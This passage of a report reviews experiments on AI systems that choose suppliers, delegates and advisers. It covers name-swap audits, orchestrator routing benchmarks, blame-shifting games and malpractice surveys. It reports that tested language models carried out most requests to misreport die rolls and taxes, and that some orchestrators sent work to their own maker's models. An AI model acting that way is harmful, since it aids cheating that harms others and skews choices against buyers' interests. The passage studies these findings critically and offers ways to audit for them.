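| Warn the model about misleading details and tell it to put quality first | Tang and colleagues | GPT-4o's losses of 6 to 20.5 points shrank to 8.5 or less |
| Tell the model that the website has no bearing on price | Song and colleagues | Almost no change |
| Supply the missing price | Song and colleagues | Favoured website chosen less often, by 2.8 to 28.3 points |
| Tell the model that the avoided retailer is usually cheap | Song and colleagues | Favoured website chosen less often, by 7.4 to 22.5 points |
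| Retrain the model on examples balanced between retailers | Song and colleagues | Amazon's share fell from between 54 and 63% to about 50% |
| Ask for a neutral comparison table first | Maier and colleagues | Sponsored choices fell from 46.9 to 1.0% in ten open models |

The warning about misleading details may have worked better than the other instructions because it concerned details written in the text, which a model can ignore. An assumption about a retailer's prices is not written in the bid. If the model has no other price to use, telling it to ignore the retailer does not provide one.

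Telling the model that the avoided retailer is cheap worked, but it is a doubtful remedy because it replaces one unchecked assumption with another and somebody has to know in advance which retailer the model avoids. Supplying the price is better because the information is true and the buyer needs it anyway, but this didn't remove the preference. One of the Qwen models still chose the favoured website about 94 per cent of the time when both products showed the same suitable price.

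Retraining came closest to removing the preference in the tests that included it. Tang and colleagues also retrained two small models on 50 hiring examples. The models' accuracy when given misleading details rose in six of eight tests and stayed the same in the other two. Most buyers can't retrain a commercial model, so this is mainly a job for the companies that make or adapt the models. Tang and colleagues point out that someone could use the same technique to add a preference.

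### An audit with the names swapped

A buyer can test a sourcing tool for favouritism without knowing how the model works. The simplest way is to give it identical bids under different supplier names and count how often each name wins. Asking the model which suppliers it prefers is a poor substitute, because Khan and colleagues found that models' stated preferences often differed from their choices in practical tasks. They recommend auditing a model under conditions close to those of actual use.

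Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, ran a test of this kind on skincare products. They listed ten products with the same price, rating and description, one with a real brand name and nine with invented ones. The real brand won all 670 trials, compared with the roughly 67 expected by chance.

The same test works on a small scale for an office-cleaning contract. Suppose the tool will choose between three firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar. The auditor takes one realistic bid, copies it twice, and changes only the firm's name. The auditor then presents the three bids in all six possible orders, so that each name comes first, second and third equally often. Repeating this with bids for 20 cleaning jobs gives 120 runs.

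Each name should win a third of the runs, or 40. Some variation is normal. If the runs are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of 120 × ⅓ × ⅔, or about 5, so a fair tool would usually give each firm between 30 and 50 wins. Suppose the results are these:

| Firm | Wins when listed first (of 40) | Wins when second (of 40) | Wins when third (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
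| Alder | 32 | 24 | 16 | 72 |
| Birch | 14 | 7 | 5 | 26 |
| Cedar | 12 | 6 | 4 | 22 |
| All firms | 58 | 37 | 25 | 120 |

Alder won 72 times, far more than the 40 or so wins expected by chance. The bid listed first won 58 times (bottom row), also more than the expected 40 or so. The tool therefore favours both Alder's name and whichever bid is listed first.

Without the rotation, the auditor's conclusion about Alder would have depended on Alder's position in the order. Its share would have been 80 per cent if it had always come first, which would have exaggerated the effect of the name, and 40 per cent if it had always come last, which is close enough to a third to look fair.

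The buyer or the tool's vendor could run this audit, but a losing bidder couldn't, because it requires the buyer's software, instructions and settings. A public buyer that has to justify its awards would have good reason to keep the results and to repeat the audit whenever the vendor changes the underlying model.

Passing the audit would not show that the tool chooses well. A tool that picked a winner at random would pass, because every name would win about a third of the time.

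Testing a model with identical bids can show that it prefers one supplier, but not how much damage the preference does. In Chu and Hou's experiment, the famous brand won every time among identical products, but they estimated that, across the three models, an unknown rival needed a rating only 0.075 stars higher to win half the time. The models also differed in ways that the test with identical products had not shown. With the smallest rating advantage tested, the unknown brand beat the famous one 92 per cent of the time with GPT-4o-mini but only 22 per cent with Claude Sonnet. To measure how strong a preference is, an auditor would have to improve one bid step by step, for instance by lowering its price, and note when it starts to win.

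Because the bids are identical, the audit also can't show whether the model favours particular content. When Chu and Hou added an invented clinical trial to an unknown brand's description, that brand beat the famous one 73 per cent of the time. When all nine unknown brands made similar claims, the famous brand again won 94 per cent of the time. Bidders therefore have a reason to write for the software, since they may otherwise lose to competitors who do. Auditors could separately test whether adding an unsupported claim to one bid makes the model choose it more often.

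The audit also would not reveal criteria written to suit one firm, because every copy of the bid would get the same points. It starts after shortlisting, so if the tool had dropped a fourth firm during screening, that firm would not appear in any of the 120 runs.

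## Experiments on AI models that choose between people, algorithms and other models

Some delegation choices are between different kinds of candidate, unlike the choice between firms that bid for the same contract and sell much the same thing. A hospital may ask an AI adviser whether a cardiologist or software should screen patients' records. An AI agent halfway through a job may have to decide whether to continue alone or pass part of the work to another model. Researchers have tested both kinds of choice in experiments where they knew each candidate's record and could check whether the model picked the better one.

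### People or algorithms

People often trust an algorithm less than a human expert even when the algorithm is more accurate, a tendency that psychologists call algorithm aversion. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested language models for this tendency by adapting two experiments that other researchers had run on people.

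In one experiment, researchers asked each model how much it would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, on a scale from 1 to 100. The tasks ranged from estimating air traffic to composing a song, and the expert was always suited to the task, such as a pilot for flying a plane. The researchers did not tell the models how well the expert or the algorithm performed.

In the other experiment, the models did see the predictors' track records. In each prompt, the researchers listed ten predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm on the same cases, along with the actual outcomes, and told the model to bet $100 on which would get the next case right. One predictor had been right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The researchers varied whether the expert or the algorithm was more accurate, so a model that went by the record alone would have bet on the expert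 about half the time. The six tasks included diagnosing heart disease and predicting whether offenders would reoffend.

The researchers repeated both experiments in January 2026 on six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average trust ratings for experts and algorithms were nearly equal, and only GPT-5 showed a statistically significant gap, in favour of the algorithm. But all six models rated the algorithm higher more often than expected by chance.

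Those two results are compatible. Suppose a model rates the algorithm 5 points higher on 18 tasks and the expert 10 points higher on the other nine. The average gap is zero, but if the model always recommended the one it rated higher, it would choose the algorithm twice as often as the expert. The newer models did tend to prefer experts for subjective tasks.

The bets had become much more accurate since the researchers first ran the experiment in mid-2024. Converting their regression coefficients into probabilities for a typical task gives these chances of betting on the better predictor:

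| Models | Better predictor | Mid-2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Human | 31% | 93% |
| Smaller | Algorithm | 78% | 98% |
| Larger | Human | 68% | 96% |
| Larger | Algorithm | 97% | Over 99% |

The newer models still did slightly better when the algorithm was the one to pick, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The 2024 results, which the paper's abstract still leads with, were very different. All eight models tested gave experts higher trust ratings, by 5 to 31 points on average. When they had to bet, most favoured the algorithm, even when shown that the expert had the better record. This preference disappeared when the researchers labelled both predictors as algorithms, so the human label was probably the cause.

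By 2026 this mismatch had shrunk and slightly reversed, and models favoured algorithms more in their ratings than in their bets. A company that tested its adviser in 2024 and found that it favoured human staff in its ratings would be wrong to expect the same of its successor. The researchers could not say why the models changed, but they suggest better reasoning and training text that was more favourable to AI as possible reasons.

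A different experiment found that models deferred to people, at least to those labelled experts. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions along with answers that supposedly came from friends, human experts or other language models. When nine experts agreed on a wrong answer to a reading question, the models followed them 36.5 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for nine language models. Friends had about as little influence as the language models.

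So the word "expert" seems to matter more than "human", which also complicates the trust ratings. Bo and colleagues compared a human expert with a plain "algorithm". In 2024, their models rated an "expert algorithm" higher than the plain one and an "LLM agent" lower. The models still preferred the human in both variations, so the label explains only part of the gap. But anyone who asks an adviser to choose between "our experienced claims team" and "a chatbot" influences the answer by describing the options that way.

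Open-ended questions leave the most room for such influences. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked to recommend options in several fields repeatedly ranked AI first. A manager deciding whether software should replace two claims assessors would do better to give the adviser the error rates of both the assessors and the software, since current models usually read a simple record correctly, though real records are messier than ten cases with known outcomes. If nobody has measured those error rates, even a confident recommendation cannot be based on evidence about that office.

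### Choosing another model for the job

An orchestrator is an AI agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents or models. It acts as both adviser and delegator, often unsupervised. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how well models split and assign tasks when nobody has given them fixed roles.

Eleven models from seven makers each served as orchestrator, with the other ten available as delegates. The tasks were general research questions, customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop, and jobs that required sending correct commands to other software. Each model worked through 425 tasks under five conditions, for a total of 23,375 task runs.

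The orchestrator could do a task itself or use a tool to call another model up to ten times per task. The delegate received only the instructions the orchestrator wrote for it, not the earlier conversation.

The researchers had set aside a fifth of the original tasks to measure each model's success rate on seven skills, such as finding information and doing calculations. For each handover, a simple program identified the skill the orchestrator had mostly been using. Routing fidelity is the share of handovers that went to the model with the highest success rate on that skill.

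The five conditions differed in what the orchestrator could learn about the other models. The counts of well-chosen handovers below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Information about the other models | Handovers scored | Sent to the best-suited model | Routing fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 48 | 14.2% |
| Makers' claims and public rankings, in the instructions | 227 | 17 | 7.5% |
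| Measured success rates, in the instructions | 250 | 52 | 20.8% |
| Summaries by two AI judges, in the instructions | 233 | 36 | 15.5% |
| Measured success rates, available to look up | 122 | 36 | 29.5% |

(In the three middle conditions, the orchestrator could also look up a fuller profile.)

Orchestrators that knew only the delegates' names did little better than picking one of the ten at random, which would give a fidelity of about 10 per cent. Those given makers' claims did worse than those given nothing. A published claim that a model leads its rivals on some test may have little bearing on the subtask at hand, and it draws the orchestrator's attention to a famous name.

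Fidelity doubled when the orchestrator could look up measured success rates, mainly because it made fewer poor handovers. These fell from 291 to 86, while well-chosen handovers also fell, from 48 to 36. Fewer poor handovers may be as useful to an organisation as more good ones, since a delegator that keeps work it has no good reason to hand over also has fewer delegates to supervise.

Fidelity is a rough measure. The handovers per task reported in DecisionBench imply a total of roughly 3,300, of which the researchers scored only about a third. A few models made a large share of the scored handovers. In the four conditions with profiles, 688 of the 832 scored handovers fell under one skill, making correctly formed calls to software tools. The program uses that label by default for any tool call that fits no other category. An orchestrator might have had a sensible reason for its choice that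 this label doesn't reflect.

Even so, 29.5 per cent is low for an orchestrator that could check the figures. Training may improve these choices. *SciOrch* (2026) describes an orchestrator trained to pass science questions to specialist models. In six of nine disciplines, the model it called most often was the most accurate one available. But in chemistry, it sent over half of the questions it handed over to Gemini 3 Pro, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the better score.

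### Favouring models from the same maker

Some orchestrators also passed a surprising amount of work to models from their own maker. DecisionBench measures this self-preference by dividing the share of handovers that went to models from the same maker by the share expected from random choice.

Suppose a pool of 11 models includes three from one company, and one of the three is the orchestrator. Two of its ten possible delegates come from the same company, so choosing at random would send them 20 per cent of its handovers. If it sends them 40 per cent, the ratio is 40 ÷ 20, or 2. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means that the orchestrator chooses its maker's other models less often than it would at random.

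No company had more than two models in the actual pool, so chance was 10 per cent. The ratio can't be calculated for Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax, which had only one model each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest ratio, at 3.65. DeepSeek's two models had ratios of 1.85 and 1.53, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had 1.48. Anthropic's models showed no preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose Gemini 3 Flash less often than chance, with a ratio of 0.70.

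Some of these figures rest on very few handovers. DeepSeek V4 Pro's ratio of 1.85 comes from only 27 handovers, 5 of which went to the other DeepSeek model, compared with about 3 expected by chance. A model choosing at random would send 5 or more there about one time in eight. GPT-5.5 made only 52 handovers, but 19 went to the other OpenAI model, compared with an expected 5, which is very unlikely to be luck. Gemini 3 Flash's preference is smaller but also fairly reliable, because it is based on 594 handovers.

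A ratio above 1 does not prove favouritism, however, because a good delegator would not choose at random. If GPT-5.4 was the best delegate for many of GPT-5.5's subtasks, GPT-5.5 should have chosen it often. A fairer baseline would be how often other makers' models chose GPT-5.4 for similar work. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of baseline for software and found that coding agents chose their maker's services up to 39.2 percentage points more often than unaffiliated models did.

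The product a model runs in can affect its choices more than which model it is. *The Quiet Bundling*, a newsletter post about coding agents, describes an experiment in which agents had to appoint AI models as judges in matters such as certifying an election or settling a contract dispute. Inside Anthropic's command-line product, Claude Opus 4.6 appointed Claude 92 per cent of the time, even when the prompt recommended a competitor. The same model appointed Claude only 7 per cent of the time through the plain API.

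According to the post, the likely cause is that the product's standing instructions tell the model it is Claude and mention Anthropic's tools. This fits Lehr and colleagues' finding that telling a model its name could create a preference. It also makes responsibility easier to assign, because a company can explain instructions its staff wrote, while nobody can fully explain what a model learned in training.

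The same agents showed no meaningful favouritism when they graded code labelled as their own maker's. So a vendor could truthfully report that its model grades competitors fairly, while its product still gives most of the work to the vendor's other models. A buyer would have to test how the product hands over work, separately from the self-promotion that models show when asked which product to buy.

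### Why better choices barely changed the results

Doubling the fidelity made almost no difference to how well the orchestrators did their tasks. They succeeded on 40.7 per cent of the research questions with names only, and 40.8 per cent when they could look up success rates. The corresponding figures were 69.5 and 69.4 per cent for the customer-service tasks, and 53.6 and 53.9 per cent for the software commands.

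The main reason is probably that orchestrators rarely delegated. In the customer-service tasks, they made 89 handovers in 7,260 runs. Even in the research tasks, where they delegated most often, most runs had no handover.

A rough calculation suggests that choosing better models for delegated tasks would raise the overall success rate only slightly. Suppose an orchestrator delegates in a fifth of its tasks, the share of handovers going to the best model rises by 15 percentage points, and the best model is 10 points more likely to succeed than the one it replaces. The overall success rate then rises by 0.2 × 0.15 × 10, or 0.3 points. DecisionBench could not have detected a gain that small. Its 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of looking up success rates runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.7, which rules out a large average improvement but not a small one.

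Some individual models changed more than the averages. Gemini 3 Flash's score on the research questions rose from 40.6 to 57.1 per cent when it could look up success rates, and its fidelity rose from 11 to 33 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell by 4.5 points. The researchers ran each combination only once, so some of these changes are noise.

The choice of delegate matters more when the orchestrator can't do any of the work itself, as in *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026). Orchestrators in that study received three kinds of notes from earlier runs: general workflows, practical tips, and descriptions of what each delegate was good at. Removing the delegate descriptions lowered scores by 2.5 points on average, more than removing either of the other two. The loss was greatest in diagnosing software failures, where the score fell from 16.4 to 12.6.

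Records of measured performance also helped in *Partial Routing* (Arya and Jain, 2026), where a capable model built web applications with help from a cheaper one. The researchers first had both models do similar jobs alone and compared their work on each type of subtask. They then told the capable model which types to delegate. It scored 70.2 out of 100 without a delegate, 75.6 when it delegated on its own judgement, and 78.5 with the guidance.

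The guidance did not always help. With a more cautious version, which told the lead model to keep most of the work, the score was 65.4, lower than with no delegate. On a set of command-line tasks, 28 of 46 runs passed with the best guidance, against 25 with unguided delegation. The lead model passed 27 with only a list of the subtasks and no delegate, so much of that small gain may have come from better planning.

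DecisionBench estimates that if each orchestrator had handed every task to the best-suited model, success would have risen by about 27 points on the research questions, 15 on customer service and 31 on software commands.

This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the delegate receives everything it needs and that coordinating the work adds no overhead. If delegates achieved only 70 per cent of their measured success rates, the gains would shrink to between 6 and 19 points. Much of the gain would come from weak models passing whole tasks to strong ones. MiniMax M2.5, for example, would go from 17 to 80 per cent on the research questions. An organisation willing to pay for the stronger model could get much of that improvement by using it from the start.

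Losing information in the handover is a serious problem. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) compared a model that searched the web itself with one that had to delegate the searching to a copy of itself. Since the delegate was the same model, any difference came from the handover, not from a poor choice of delegate. On facts more recent than the models' training, accuracy was 75 per cent without delegation, 66 per cent when delegation was required and 64 per cent when it was optional. When delegation was optional, the models answered 21 per cent of all items, covering both old and recent facts, from memory.

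Orchestrators sometimes gave the wrong instructions. One was asked when the book *The Calamity Club* came out and told its delegate to look for a film of that name. Another's delegate answered that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator decided from memory that the date was 2022 and concluded that the delegate was wrong. Whether to delegate and how to word the instructions can therefore matter as much as the choice of delegate.

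### What an auditor misses by checking only results

The five conditions in DecisionBench had similar success rates, but orchestrators chose the best-suited model four times as often in one condition as in another, and GPT-5.5 sent more than a third of its handovers to its maker's other model. An auditor who compared only the success rates would miss both findings.

One could argue that this does no harm, since a customer who wants a correct answer and gets one has no obvious reason to care which model produced it. The argument has some merit here, because fidelity is a rough measure and some of the "poor" choices may have been good. If any of six delegates could complete a simple subtask, insisting on the best one would be wasteful.

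Letting orchestrators look up success rates saved time and money on the research tasks, although the answers were no better. The tasks took 79 seconds on average, compared with 105 seconds when orchestrators had only the names, and the average cost fell from 21.1 to 19.9 cents. Fewer handovers probably explain much of the saving.

Other harms do not appear in a score. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026) warns that delegating tasks to external services can create privacy, security and accountability risks. If an orchestrator sends a payroll file to an outside model to check the addition, the total may be correct, but the employees' bank details have gone to a company their employer never chose.

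Checking results is also a slow way to discover a poor delegate. Suppose one model processes 98 per cent of invoices correctly and another 95 per cent, and an auditor checks 100 invoices from each. About one time in six, the worse model will make as few errors as the better one, or fewer. An auditor who instead examined the orchestrator's choice, and the information it had at the time, would not have to wait for enough mistakes to accumulate. EU financial law similarly requires banks to assess technology suppliers before signing contracts with them.

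When something does go wrong, the final answer can also point to the wrong party. In the case of *A Gathering of Shadows*, the delegate found the right year and the orchestrator rejected it. Someone who saw only a wrong date would probably suspect the model that did the searching. (Finding the agent at fault in a longer chain is a harder problem.)

The reply is therefore reasonable for a cheap, low-risk task whose result somebody can check, but much weaker for work that involves confidential data or in which errors are rare and expensive.

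Somebody has to record the choices before anyone can audit them. *MetaRoute-Bench* recommends keeping complete traces so that engineers can find unnecessary calls that don't show in the final answer. A useful record of each handover would include the instructions, the available delegates, the information the orchestrator had about them and the answer returned. SwarmBench goes further and scores how well an orchestrator splits the work, assigns it and combines the results, though it relies partly on another language model for the scoring.

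A record of one system's choices doesn't show what different choices would have achieved. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of research on routing work between models, recommends comparing a delegation policy with alternatives instead of reporting only the final results. An auditor could rerun 200 logged tasks under three policies: the orchestrator's own choices, always using the delegate with the best record, and no delegation. If the tasks turn out as well without delegation as with the orchestrator's choices, the organisation is making handovers it doesn't need.

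Many customers could not run that comparison. Someone who buys a finished product may see only the answer and the bill, while the vendor holds the records and decides which delegates are available. A vendor that also earns money from the delegates has little reason to offer the comparison, so a customer would have to ask for access to the records before signing the contract.

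## Experiments on who gets blamed when people delegate or follow advice

Someone who expects the delegate to be blamed when work goes wrong has a reason to delegate more, and someone who expects an AI's advice to serve as a defence has a reason to follow it. Economists have studied delegation by having volunteers divide real money. In some experiments, those who lose out can punish whoever they hold responsible. Later experiments replaced the delegate or the adviser with a machine.

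### Selfish choices through another person

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three laboratory experiments in which a principal repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, or hired an agent to decide. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. One explanation is that principals feel less responsible, while agents feel they are only carrying out orders. Principals also never have to ask for a selfish split, because they can hire an agent who makes one.

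Those experiments measured how much recipients received, while *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured whom they blamed. Students in Zurich played in groups of four: a decision-maker, a possible delegate and two receivers. Each group had 20 points to divide, worth about $2.40 apiece. The fair split gave everyone 5 points, while the unfair one gave the decision-maker and the delegate 9 each and the receivers 1 each. The decision-maker could choose a split or pass the choice to the delegate, who could not refuse it. One receiver, picked at random, could then give up a point to take up to seven points away from the other players.

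Receivers took an average of 4.27 points from a decision-maker who chose the unfair split directly. When a delegate chose it, they took 3.96 points from the delegate and 1.31 from the decision-maker.

This made delegating the most profitable option. Four in ten delegates chose the unfair split, which left the decision-maker with 9 − 1.31, or 7.69 points. The others chose the fair split, which left 5 − 0.24, or 4.76 points. Delegating therefore earned an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.73 for choosing the unfair split directly and 4.80 for the fair one. Decision-makers seem to have expected something like this, since 17 per cent delegated when receivers could not punish and 56 per cent did when receivers could.

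The players were strangers, and most played only once. In a version with ten rounds, receivers did not learn to punish delegators more, and the share of decisions delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five. But the researchers reshuffled the groups after every round, so nobody could gain a reputation for delegating to avoid blame. An office manager whose staff remember the last bad provider might avoid blame less often.

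In another version, which is closer to software, the decision-maker could delegate only to a computerised die that picked the unfair split 40 per cent of the time. Receivers took 2.98 points from a decision-maker whose die picked the unfair split, and 4.64 from one who chose it directly. The die removed a little over a third of the punishment, while a human delegate removed more than two-thirds. An AI adviser probably falls somewhere in between. Nobody can take money from it, but it gives reasons for its choices, and a company provides it.

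Bartling and Fischbacher propose a way to calculate each player's responsibility. Every player who makes the bad outcome more likely gets a share of the responsibility in proportion to that increase. Chance gets none, so a decision-maker who uses a die stays fully responsible. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal payoffs or on the players' intentions, although receivers were more lenient towards people who used the die.

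In the payroll office, suppose the manager has a 20 per cent chance of picking a provider that later underpays the staff. The AI system's recommendation of that provider raises the chance to 80 per cent, and the manager's signature raises it to 100. The recommendation accounts for 60 of the 80 points of increase, so under this measure the adviser gets three-quarters of the blame. If people see the software as a chance device, like a die, the manager gets all the blame.

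Delegates can be punished even when they have no fair option. In *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary*, Oexl and Grossman (2013) let decision-makers delegate to an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair splits. Decision-makers who delegated still escaped some punishment, and the intermediary received more punishment than when the decision-maker chose. The intermediary's position resembles that of the pilots in Elish's moral crumple zone.

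However, having someone else announce a decision does not always protect the decision-maker from blame. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announce a split that the decision-maker had chosen. When blame could be shifted, receivers punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced an unfair split than if the decision-maker did. The researchers attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the news. Blame seems to shift when someone else makes the decision, while using a messenger may only add to it.

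### Asking a machine to cheat

People may also delegate to avoid feeling dishonest, even if nobody will punish them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this by showing participants ten die rolls and paying them the reported total in cents. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it and instructed it in one of three ways.

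| Who reported | What the participant chose | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | The number to report after each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | What to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | One of three sets of sample reports | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

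The less exactly participants had to spell out the cheating, the more of them cheated. The results were almost the same in a second study, where participants could choose whether to delegate and about half did.

The figure for the dial probably overstates the effect. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only one as honest, so they classed a participant who moved it a single notch towards profit as a partial cheat. But their main findings also held when they compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories.

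In further experiments, participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, some for a person and some for a language model. About a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, participants asked machines to declare slightly less of the income (82.9 per cent) than they asked people to declare (85.0 per cent).

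Human and AI agents differed much more in how they handled dishonest requests. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models carried out about 95 per cent in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task. A person who receives a dishonest instruction can therefore act as a check on the delegator by refusing, which these models mostly did not do.

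The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The tests of remedies may stay relevant longer. Reminding the models that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity had little effect on most of them, while adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions worked best. To write such a ban, someone has to foresee the particular kind of cheating.

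Nobody in these experiments could gain more than 25 cents by cheating with the die, and no colleague or customer would find out. Larger sums might tempt more people but would also make them more afraid of being caught. The finding about vague goals still seems relevant to delegation advisers, because people often ask for advice by stating a goal. A manager who asks for the cheapest payroll provider that pays on time could easily get one that skips supplements, without having asked for that.

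Choosing a delegate by past results can have the same effect. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose one of several agents after seeing the agents' earlier die reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. An adviser that ranked delegates only by the money they brought in would make that choice for the delegator, and no one would have to look at how the delegates earned it.

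### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

Most delegation advisers leave the final decision to a person, so it also matters whether people blame someone less for a bad decision if an AI recommended it. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) surveyed about 2,000 US adults in March 2020, as stand-ins for jurors. Each read one version of a case in which an AI system advises a doctor on the dose of an ovarian cancer drug. The system recommends either the standard dose or one five times as large, the doctor follows the advice or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

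Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with US adults in 2023 and added German adults and German doctors. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so doctors' opinions matter more there than the public's. The table shows the average ratings by the dose the patient received. Higher ratings mean less blame.

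| Who rated the doctor | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Larger dose, AI agreed | Larger dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | About 6.1 | 5.31 |

The AI's agreement helped the doctor by 1.22 points in 2020 and by 0.42 points in the 2023 US sample, whichever dose the patient received. The protection lasted, but at about a third of its earlier size. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed. Among German adults, the AI's agreement barely helped a doctor who gave the larger dose.

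A doctor can choose only whether to follow the system's recommendation, not what it recommends. When the system recommended the standard dose, all four groups rated accepting the advice as more reasonable than rejecting it. When it recommended the larger dose, the 2020 participants slightly favoured accepting, and the three later groups rated the two choices about equally. Rejecting the advice was therefore sometimes the riskier choice, while following it was never clearly so.

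Hindsight may explain part of this. The patient was harmed in every version, so a doctor who rejected the advice seemed to have ignored a correct system. Real juries also see only cases that ended badly, since a patient saved because the doctor overruled the software has no reason to sue.

The ratings came from individuals who had read a short story, whereas jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with one another. Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, although the expected verdict influences the settlement. About a third of those who completed the 2020 survey failed the researchers' comprehension checks. Excluding them did not change the conclusions, but the failure rate suggests that even a simple version of such a case is hard to follow.

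Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment by a different group of researchers, published in March 2026, in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who wrongly overruled AI software that had flagged a brain bleed. Nearly 75 per cent of the jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the software flagged it, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

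The extra reading did not help the patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times, but jurors may have taken it as a sign of care or independent judgement. A manager who wrote down a preferred provider before looking at the AI's recommendation might get similar credit, and the note would at least show later whether the advice had changed the decision.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that if radiologists disagree with the AI and turn out to be wrong, "this will be used against you". According to Baird, this gives them a reason to agree with the software, and patients then bear the anxiety and cost of unnecessary follow-up tests.

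### How protection gives the adviser influence

This could affect decisions about delegating work. Suppose the office manager's own choice of payroll provider would fail 10 per cent of the time and the AI system's choice 12 per cent. The employer's displeasure with the manager amounts to 100 points after an unaided failure, but only 60 after one that the system recommended. The expected displeasure is 10 points if the manager chooses alone (0.10 × 100) and 7.2 if the manager follows the advice (0.12 × 60). The manager therefore does better by following the system, even though its choices fail more often, until its failure rate reaches about one in six.

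The point values are invented, but any discount for following advice works in the same direction. Employees at the Department of Veterans Affairs who reviewed flagged contracts may have faced a similar choice, because keeping a contract meant disagreeing with the list.

The company that sells the system gains customers who rarely overrule it, but doesn't necessarily take on the blame they avoid. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, most of the lost punishment fell on a delegate who had points to lose. Tobia and colleagues' ratings concern only the doctor's decision, so they do not show whether participants transferred the blame to the software's maker or let it disappear. (The lawsuit against Workday will help settle how far US courts let a seller avoid it.)

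One could reply that people should be blamed for ignoring good advice. If an AI system chooses doses better than doctors do, a legal incentive to follow it will save patients. Tobia and colleagues see their results as good news for useful medical tools for roughly this reason. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) notes that liability is also likely to influence the hospitals that install AI tools and the developers who create them.

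The reply depends on the advice being good, and people who assign blame often don't know whether it is. Telling them may help. Medicine@Brown (2025) reports on an earlier study by the radiology researchers, in which half the mock jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed. The share fell to a third when jurors learned how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan. Penn State also reports that jurors in that study who knew the error rates were more lenient towards radiologists. For a delegation adviser, the equivalent figure would be how often its recommended providers fail, which a buyer could ask the seller to publish. A manager could then cite a poor record to defend overruling the system, and would have to justify following it despite that record.

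### AI agents on the organisation chart

Expecting someone else to take the blame may also make people check work less carefully. In July 2026 the trade press reported that managers miss more errors when they think of an AI agent as an employee. The reports are based on *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a paper by Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at Boston Consulting Group. Dunham (2026) describes the paper in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

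About 1,200 managers in human resources and finance had 20 minutes to review the same five documents, which contained deliberate errors. The researchers told one group that the documents came from an AI tool, another that they came from an AI employee named ALEX-3, and a third that they came from a human employee named Alex.

For most managers the label made little difference. But the managers whose employers already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, about 23 per cent, caught about 16 per cent fewer errors in the work of the "AI employee" than in that of the "AI tool".

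They were also more likely to ask someone else to check the AI employee's documents. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (2026) puts the increase in such requests at 44 per cent. This suggests that they did not simply trust the AI more. In Wiles's interpretation, managers stop seeing the errors as their own once the AI has a job title. If the second reviewer assumes that the first has read the document carefully, it may never get a careful reading.

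There were roughly 275 affected managers, about 90 per label, so the effect could be considerably larger or smaller than 16 per cent. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but the managers' employers had already decided whether to put AI agents on their charts. Working with a chart that includes AI agents may teach managers to leave checking to others, or companies that adopt such charts may already have managers who do this.

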